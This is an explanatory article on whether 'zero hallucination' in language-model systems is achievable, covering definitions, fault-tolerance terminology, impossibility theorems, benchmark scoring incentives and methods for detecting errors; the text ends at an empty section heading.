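# Zero hallucination as a design goal: can model errors be detected, located and corrected by layers of checks?

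## What "zero hallucination" can mean

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that a model presents as true but that is false or not supported by the source it should rest on. The word applies mostly to large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. These models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by style. Some companies and researchers have made "zero hallucination" a design goal for products that rely on these models. The phrase can describe the model, the system around it, or a test result, and whether the goal is achievable depends on which one they mean.

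### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and a disputed word

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into factual errors and faithfulness errors, and later surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep this division. A factual error conflicts with facts about the world, while a faithfulness error conflicts with a document, an instruction, or the result of a tool (such as a calculator or a search engine) that the model received along with the question.

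*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. Jon Fosse won it, so this is a factual error, and a reader needs an outside record of the prize to spot it. In the second, a model summarises a news article about a company called TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A reader can spot this error from the article alone, whether or not TechCorp exists.

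Either kind can occur without the other. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is false, even though it is faithful to the article. If a summary adds a true fact from elsewhere, it is accurate but unfaithful, and summarisation researchers have long counted this as a hallucination.

Much of the disagreement over definitions starts from cases like one imagined by Liu and colleagues. A model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state which standard they are using. An evaluator names a reference world *W*, which may be a document,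 a database or a simulator, and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. A truth function *T* then labels each claim *c* in the answer to a question *x* as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination exactly when *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim.

This formula does not count claims with the third value, "unknown", as hallucinations, so an invented detail passes whenever the reference doesn't address it. A broader definition counts every claim that the reference fails to support, which catches these inventions but also flags some true statements. Systems that must guarantee their answers generally need the broader definition.

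Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer that expresses doubt is a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident wrong answers, because an answer that begins "I am not sure, but maybe" warns the reader. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 of these papers' first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. A published hallucination rate may therefore include many answers in which the model expressed doubt.

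Other objections concern the vocabulary. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the philosophical complaint that "hallucination" suggests misperception, whereas a language model is indifferent to truth. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Augenstein and colleagues in distinguishing hallucination, a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, from factuality, which needs an outside authority. Many papers also speak of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, but they use these terms so inconsistently that "factual" and "faithfulness" are safer. By the older convention, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one goes beyond it. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) measures the extrinsic kind against the model's training data. *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, from the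 German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, more or less reverses the older convention and calls it extrinsic when a model misreports information it was given.

All these definitions need something to compare the output with. This reference may be a document, a database, a calculation, a formal rule, a second model or a person.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had to build reliable machines from unreliable parts long before language models existed. Their standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. Avižienis originated the concept of fault tolerance in 1967 while working on long-life computers for spacecraft.

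In this vocabulary a *failure* is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, whether established or only supposed. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. An error can disappear before it does harm, for instance when the program overwrites the wrong value, and many errors never reach the user at all. (Writers on language models use "error" more loosely, for any wrong output, and outside this chain that does no harm.)

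The chain repeats from one level to the next, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. Suppose a language model inside an insurer's software gives a false answer. The model has failed, but the software has not failed yet, since it can still correct or withhold the answer before a customer reads it. The *generator* is the model that produces the answer. A *checker* is any program, model or person that judges the generator's output, and a *layer* is one stage between generator and user that checks, repairs or withholds an answer.

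*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traces a real chain of this kind through a system that used a language model to help summarise about 290 notes every night. A malformed character in scraped web text broke a file-writing step. The system then sent a truncated request and received an error message in reply. A logging function wrote its diagnostics to the stream that the calling program read as data, so a cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A language model later in the process turned this material into a fluent industry analysis. In the engineers' terms, the logging function contained a dormant fault, the malformed character activated it, the strings in the cache were the error, and the analysis was the failure. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent the diagnostics elsewhere.

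Nobody received a warning that night. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure *signalled* when the system detects it and warns the user, and *unsignalled* otherwise. The detection mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of breakdowns in the infrastructure that serves language models, finds that the most dangerous ones are overwhelmingly silent, with the server returning a success code along with corrupted content.

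There are two broad ways to act on the chain. Fault *prevention* keeps faults from arising, while fault *tolerance* accepts that some will arise and tries to avoid failures by detecting errors and recovering from them. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, make nearly the same distinction for language models. Prevention changes the data or the training, while detection and mitigation deal with output that already exists. Programmers have argued over the two attitudes for decades. Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, presents the argument as a classroom discussion. One pupil insists on provably correct programs and calls anything less unethical. Another replies that even a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, so dependable software has to tolerate errors. Avižienis and colleagues want to combine both methods, since neither is perfect. They describe their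 definitions as goals that "can rarely if ever be fully reached".

### Three readings of zero

On the first reading, the model never errs. This is prevention carried through to the end, and it would make every later check superfluous.

On the second reading, the model may err but no error reaches the user unflagged. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) defends this reading, calling zero hallucination "a property a system enforces" rather than one a model has. The paper comes from FlowX.AI, a company that sells such systems, and describes its layered design, HALO. In the older vocabulary, the goal is to have no unsignalled failures, but signalled ones are allowed. A system that replies that it cannot establish the amount of a claim has still failed to serve the person who asked, and Avižienis and colleagues count the absence of service as incorrect service.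 Researchers call such a reply *abstention*, and the share of requests that still get an answer *coverage*.

On the third reading, "zero hallucination" means that nobody saw an error in a test, which describes only the sample tested. A system that errs once in a thousand answers will answer a hundred test questions without a mistake about nine times in ten.

Advertising tends to blur the three meanings. Răduță and colleagues cite a Stanford evaluation which found that legal research tools marketed by vendors as hallucination-free still fabricated citations and misstated court decisions. Taking "zero" literally is also risky. Avižienis and colleagues warn that an unjustifiably strict requirement can make a project fail, and give the example of AAS, an American air traffic control system. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and the new contract of 1994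 allowed five minutes. Their own criterion for a dependable system is less strict than zero failures, requiring only that it avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

### One wrong total

The second reading asks a system to do several things that are easy to run together, and a small example separates them. An invoice lists two items, one for 400.00 and one for 834.56. A model that reads the invoice gets both items right but reports a total of 1,243.56. (Răduță and colleagues use the same slip, two transposed digits, in a worked example.)

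A short program adds the items, gets 1,234.56, and compares that with the reported total. The two differ by 9.00, so at least one figure is wrong. The error is *detectable*, meaning that some available check can show that the output contains an error.

The program cannot identify which figure is wrong. The total may be 9.00 too high, the first item may have been 409.00 on the page, or the second may have been 843.56. Any one of these corrections would make the sum come out. Bookkeepers know that a difference divisible by nine often means that someone has swapped two digits, but that doesn't identify the wrong figure here, because a swap could explain an error in either the total or the second item (834.56 for 843.56). *Localisability* is the further question of whether a check can identify which phrase, claim or step is wrong, which the sum check cannot do.

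The source document can settle which figure is wrong. A search of the invoice finds 400.00 and 834.56 but not 1,243.56, and it finds 1,234.56 next to the words "Total Due". This locates the error and supplies the right figure. An error is *correctable* when someone can replace it with the right content, or undo its effects, without doing new damage. The last condition matters because a system that checks only the arithmetic might change the second item to 843.56. The sum would then balance, but the record would hold two wrong figures instead of one. This risk is why Avižienis and colleagues, who divide the removal of faults into verification, diagnosis and correction, want engineers to repeat the verification after a correction. Here the repeated sum check would pass, so only checking the document again would reveal the damage.

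An error that can be detected and located can't always be corrected. If a model cites a court decision that never took place, a librarian with a complete register of cases can identify the exact words that are wrong, but there may be no right citation to replace them. If the accounts department has already paid 1,243.56 instead of 1,234.56, correcting the record is easy, but somebody still has to recover the extra 9.00.

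All three also depend on the checks and references available. If the model had misread the second item as 843.56 and the total as 1,243.56, the sum check would have passed both, though a comparison with the document would still have exposed the errors. The sum check is still a *sound checker*, meaning that it never passes an output that breaks the rule it tests, which is that the items add up to the total. The customer, however, needs the total to be the amount owed. If the supplier billed the same item twice, the sum check and the document search will both pass an invoice that overcharges the customer. The difference between the rule a checker tests and what the user needs is the *specification gap*.

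### Counting what gets through

Most checkers are not sound, and people describe their performance with rates. Suppose the model reads 1,000 invoices and reports the wrong total for 100 of them, and a checker sorts the results as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong totals | 80 | 20 |
| 900 right totals | 45 | 855 |

The 20 wrong totals that pass are *misses*, and the 45 right totals that the checker flags are *false alarms*. *Recall* is the share of errors that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are errors, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The *escape rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and reach the user unflagged, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Under the second reading, the goal is to bring this rate to zero. If the system withholds every flagged total, coverage falls to 87.5%, and the user receives 875 totals, of which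 20, or 2.3%, are wrong. Reports sometimes give the 2% figure and sometimes the 2.3% figure.

Recall describes the checker, but precision and escape rate also depend on the generator. If the same checker is paired with a better model that gets only 20 totals in 1,000 wrong, it flags 16 of the errors and misses 4, so the escape rate drops to 0.4%. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct totals, the same 5% as before. Precision therefore falls from 64% to about 25%. The clerk who reviews the flags now finds about three in four of them groundless, so the system can easily seem worse to the clerk even though fewer errors escape.

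Many checkers give each output a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which to flag an output. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates such a checker across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right output, the wrong one scores higher in all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. A high AUROC does not determine the escape rate, which depends on where the designer puts the threshold and how often the generator is wrong.

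How much a second layer of checking helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If the second checker also has 80% recall and its misses are independent of the first checker's, it catches 16 of the 20 wrong totals that got through, and 4 escape. In the worst case, it misses the same 20 totals and they all escape. Checkers have *correlated misses* when they miss the same errors more often than independent checkers would.

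### Attainable, or only a new name?

Taken literally, the second reading can be satisfied by a system that prints a warning under every answer or declines every request, since no error would then reach a user unflagged. The goal is therefore meaningful only if the system must also answer some minimum share of requests and keep false alarms below some limit.

With those conditions added, a sceptic can say that the reading only moves the problem. Nobody knows how to build a model that never errs, so the designer builds checkers that must never miss an error, and those are fallible too. Avižienis and colleagues noted that the mechanisms of fault tolerance themselves need protection against faults. Răduță and colleagues concede the main point in their limitations, under the heading "Containment is not elimination". They say that some residual escape rate remains, so by their own account zero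 is a goal to approach, not one a system reaches.

The sceptic dismisses the invoice example too quickly. The model could misread the page in countless ways, but the sum check, if programmed correctly, catches every breach of its one rule. The escape rate for this one class of error is therefore zero. Checking can be much easier than generating, and where it is, the second reading of "zero hallucination" does more than rename the problem.

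Checking an output is not always easier than producing it. *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) notes that a database can be used to reject an output that contradicts its records, but not to assess an invented entity that conflicts with none of them. It is not yet known how many of the claims people want from language models can be checked against a reference and an exact rule, as the invoice total can, and how many are like the invented entity. For claims of the second kind, it is also unclear whether more layers can bring the escape rate close enough to zero to justify the term "zero hallucination", or whether they only replace the model's errors with the checker's.

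## Why errors are hard to remove from the model itself

In the strictest sense, zero hallucination means that the model itself never errs. Two lines of mathematical work seem to rule this out. One is statistical and concerns facts that a model has had too little chance to learn. The other comes from the theory of computation and applies to any program. Whether these proofs also apply to a system built from layers of checks depends on whether the system satisfies their premises.

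### Writing an answer and judging one

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to assign probabilities to text by predicting the next word across a huge body of writing. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining alone produces errors, even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026.

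Their method is to compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They treat the model as a probability distribution over a finite set of plausible statements, which consists of a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. The judging test draws a statement from the distribution behind the training text half the time, and picks one uniformly at random from *E* the other half. Any language model can take this test by a simple rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then connects the two tasks:

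err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts in the judging test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts under the rule and their total probability in the training distribution.

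The factor of 2 comes from how the test draws its statements. If the rule wrongly accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the test draws it with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|). The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. If the rule wrongly rejects some true statements, the model gives each of them a low probability, and all of them together at most |*V*|/|*E*|. A calibrated model must still give all rejected statements together, true and false, about as much probability as the training distribution does, so the rest of that probability goes to false statements.

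One person's birthday can illustrate the formula. Leap years aside, one statement of the date is true and 364 are false. If the training data never mention the birthday, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The rule accepts no dates, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

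### Facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates how often a model will face a question like this. It assumes that the right answers follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

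err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts the model has never seen, even though it could memorise the ones that appear once. This reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. If a naturalist's net contains many species represented by a single insect, there are probably many more species that the net has missed. Likewise, if many birthdays occur only in one obituary, many others occur nowhere in the data, and the model gets those wrong.

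Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons. The second term of the bound is then 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18% of such questions. With 1 million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the bound drops to 7.7%. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as a singleton rate of 20% implying an error rate of at least 20%, but this is a good approximation only for large data sets. They also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the bound, so no general proof could raise the bound much.

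The theory fits the observation that models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since the training data mention every capital many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, reports that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship. It fits invented references less well. The titles of published works also appear in many places, yet models are notorious for making titles up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents this information poorly, and remark that a database of titles would be more reliable.

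A better model can avoid errors of this kind. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and correctly counts one. But a better model still cannot supply a birthday that isn't in its training data.

### The way out through "I don't know"

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows for this through δ, which is large here because the model gives that reply much more often than its training text does. In the birthday example, suppose that "I don't know" also counts as valid, and that the training distribution gives it a probability of 0.1 and the true date 0.9. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, so the rule accepts that reply and rejects the true date, which makes err_iiv 0.45. The gap δ is 1 minus 0.1, or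 0.9. Twice 0.45 minus 0.9 is zero, and the small remaining term takes the bound just below zero.

Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. Its standard objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is how steeply this penalty changes when the model's probabilities are scaled up or down in a simple way. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the penalty. Post-training has no such constraint, and OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have only been pretrained. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

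### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many models still hallucinate often after post-training, although post-training could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to choose and advertise models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

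If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and not answering scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking the two models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

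In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran four larger models on the same questions, with default settings. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
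| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point. The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

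Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics* as a remedy, which state the penalty for errors in the question. When they did this, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty the model had no reason to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers. This supports their claim that scoring affects which safeguards developers adopt, but they trained no new models, so it does not establish that a model trained under such scoring would hallucinate less. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, even though they were told the penalty, so each would have done better by declining every question.

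### A truth that defeats every model

The argument from the theory of computation does not depend on assumptions about training data. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that returns some string for every question, and assume a ground-truth function that gives each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if its answer to at least one question differs from the correct one, however long it has been trained.

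The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and a list of all possible questions, both numbered from 0. It then defines a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question.

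The theorem holds for any architecture and any amount of data, but it also allows the ground truth to be anything at all. If question 0 asks for the capital of France and model 0 answers "Paris", the proof defines a ground truth in which "Paris" is wrong. It therefore establishes that no model is right under every possible truth, whereas users need a model that is right under the actual one. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real world, and they list some less artificial tasks. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question cannot write out all 2^*n* strings of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, since there are too many. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, it also cannot always determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. These limits are real, but few of them affect factual questions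 such as what a company's revenue was last quarter.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the construction and concludes that hallucination is inevitable in any learning system operating over open-ended domains.

### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

The theorem is about how many questions a model gets wrong, but users care how often they run into an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, but deny that it explains any practical problem. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that gets every question from number 21 onwards wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

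Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training procedure can push the probability of error below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever questions people ask. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The training questions come independently from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. (The proof would still essentially work if only the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable.)
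- There is enough training data.
- To know in advance how much is enough, the developer must also know how quickly long questions become rare.

The procedure in the proof is a program called Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when a user asks the same question, and otherwise returns an empty string. With enough data, nearly every question users ask is already stored.

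The amount of data required is enormous because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10^28 strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no procedure can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They conclude that a realistic guarantee would have to use regularities of language, not that real models need this much data. Nobody has yet stated those regularities in a form that mathematicians can use. The result removes one reason to think that errors must be frequent, but it does not provide a practical way to make them rare.

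It also agrees with the statistical theorem. With that much data, almost every question that users ask would occur many times, so the singleton rate and the bound would both approach zero. Real training sets are far smaller, and many facts appear in them once or not at all. The bound by Kalai and colleagues is therefore the more relevant of the two results for rare facts.

The proof by Rote Memorizer's inventors counts the empty string as an error whenever it is not an acceptable answer. They do not pursue the alternative of counting it as an abstention. The program would then never err, because every answer it gives is supported by the training data. More data would increase its coverage, while its error rate would be zero from the start.

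### Adding lookup and checks

Kalai and colleagues describe a similar system, made up of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything outside its range. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. So no theorem can show that every useful system must hallucinate, and the theorems above are not stated that broadly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also call their main theorem "inapplicable" to models that draw on outside knowledge, though they consider it an open question how well this approach scales.

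The diagonal argument takes the models as given and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. This construction fails if a system consults an outside record of the truth, because its answers then change along with the truth.

The theorem still applies when a second language model is added, because Xu and colleagues treat a group of models as one larger model. They infer that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by checking itself. Such checks can still reduce errors considerably, as the SimpleQA results show. But checking an answer with a similar model may add very little information, whereas consulting a register of court decisions adds information that the generator may lack.

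Looking up facts does not prevent every error. No search will find a birthday that nobody has published, and a model that developers have rewarded for guessing may still guess when the search finds nothing. Retrieved documents also do not help a model count letters. A layered system can avoid these errors only by recognising them, which it cannot always do, or by declining to answer, which makes it less useful. The theorems allow both options but rule out a model that answers every question from its training alone and is always right.

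### Error rates of current models

Published error rates for recent models are now low, but they depend heavily on how developers measure them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%. About two hours later, OpenAI had lowered this to 2%, less than half the original figure, and had lowered the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) traced these changes through archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI continued to revise the metric afterwards. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its "best estimate of available model performance". The 2% rate also cannot be properly compared with the 28% to 47% in the table above without knowing which questions the test contained,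 whether the model could search the web, and how the test treated abstentions.

Hallucination rates have not fallen with every release. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, more than twice the rate of the earlier model o1.

OpenAI's results for gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, are older than those for Astra but show the effect of lookup separately. The tests ask for long factual answers, and the rate is the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact, and 3.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% on the same tests. Web search helped most with biographies,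 which probably involve many facts that the training data mention once or not at all.

Even a 1% error rate per claim leaves many long answers with errors. If answers contain 50 claims each and errors are independent, about two in five will contain at least one false claim.

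## When an error can be detected

Whether a checker can detect an error depends on both the error and what the checker compares the claim with. Suppose a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Comparing the answer with a list of laureates exposes the error, but a spelling checker misses it. Asking the model again exposes the error only if the model names someone else the next time.

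A reader can reject a self-contradictory answer without looking anything up, by comparing two of its sentences and seeing that they cannot both be true. Even this check uses a reference, which is the rest of the answer.

### Signs of uncertainty in the model

Many detectors use the model itself as the reference and look for signs that it was uncertain. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it writes that a treaty dates from 1987, but gave 1987 a probability of 25% and 1986 a probability of 22%, it had little basis for choosing 1987 over 1986.

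In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) built a detector from these probabilities. For each token of a response, they recorded the probabilities of 20 candidates and added five summary measures, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. They trained a small neural network on about 60,000 labelled responses to estimate from the whole sequence whether a response contains a hallucination. On a test covering ten kinds of task, from summaries to mathematics, the version for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for response length alone.

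The detector does not carry over well to other models. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to probabilities from another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, its F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.54, and random guessing would have scored 0.51. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it is averaged over right and wrong responses. Results also vary widely between test sets. On answers that Llama wrote itself, the AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD and 0.65 on CoQA, which both ask questions about given passages, and 0.59 on XSUM, a set of summaries.

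Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may hesitate between "Paris" and "It is Paris" without any doubt about the city. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in papers of 2023 and 2024, removes much of this confusion. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, the entropy in its simplest form is

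*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Kalai and colleagues used the same principle in the check they added on SimpleQA, in which a model answers twice and compares the answers.

A third kind of detector reads the model's *activations*, the numbers that it computes in its inner layers while it processes text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such detectors, called *probes*, to flag invented names, dates and citations. Their simplest probe takes the activations **h** at a token from a layer near the end of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results. A standard function σ then turns the sum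 into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

The probe learns its weights **w** and constant *b* from text in which another model has labelled each entity as supported or not. The generator already computes the activations, so the probe can flag a name almost as soon as the generator writes it.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A more elaborate probe, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, it caught 72% of the unsupported ones. But many errors involve no invented entity. If a model credits a real scientist with another scientist's discovery, the scientist and the discovery are both real, and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues call such errors the main gap in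 their method.

### Falsehoods that the model repeats

A model's uncertainty is a poor way to detect errors it makes with confidence. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's standard answer to a question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if all 16 meant the same. They then tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples, mixing each kind with right answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia.

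| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe in a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition when the model repeats the same error. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, so the error looks as trustworthy as the most stable right answer. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary and so look more suspect than the errors. The results for the other signals are more informative. Detection from token probabilities also drops to near chance, while probes lose accuracy but remain useful, which suggests that the activations carry some information about the error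 that never appears in the answers.

Tan and colleagues found that varying errors were much rarer in models with about 70 billion parameters than in models with 1 or 3 billion, but self-consistent errors were not. Self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling cannot detect, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They call an error a *confabulation* if the model never gives the right answer or expresses doubt, even when they rephrase the question or vary the instructions and the randomness. Confabulations made up 36% of the wrong answers, and the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed an average of 34% of them. When the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% of the wrong answers, but the detectors missed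 50% of those that remained. These averages are rough because the individual detectors differed widely, but they suggest that teaching a model to abstain removes many errors and leaves ones that are harder to detect from its uncertainty. Of the signals based on uncertainty, internal activations worked best on confabulations.

Checking answers with a second model helps more than refining the measure of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores. The last row of the table shows the result. Of the four second models they compared, a bigger model from a different family gave the largest gain. A falsehood that both models learned from the same popular misconception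 could still go undetected.

### Comparison with evidence

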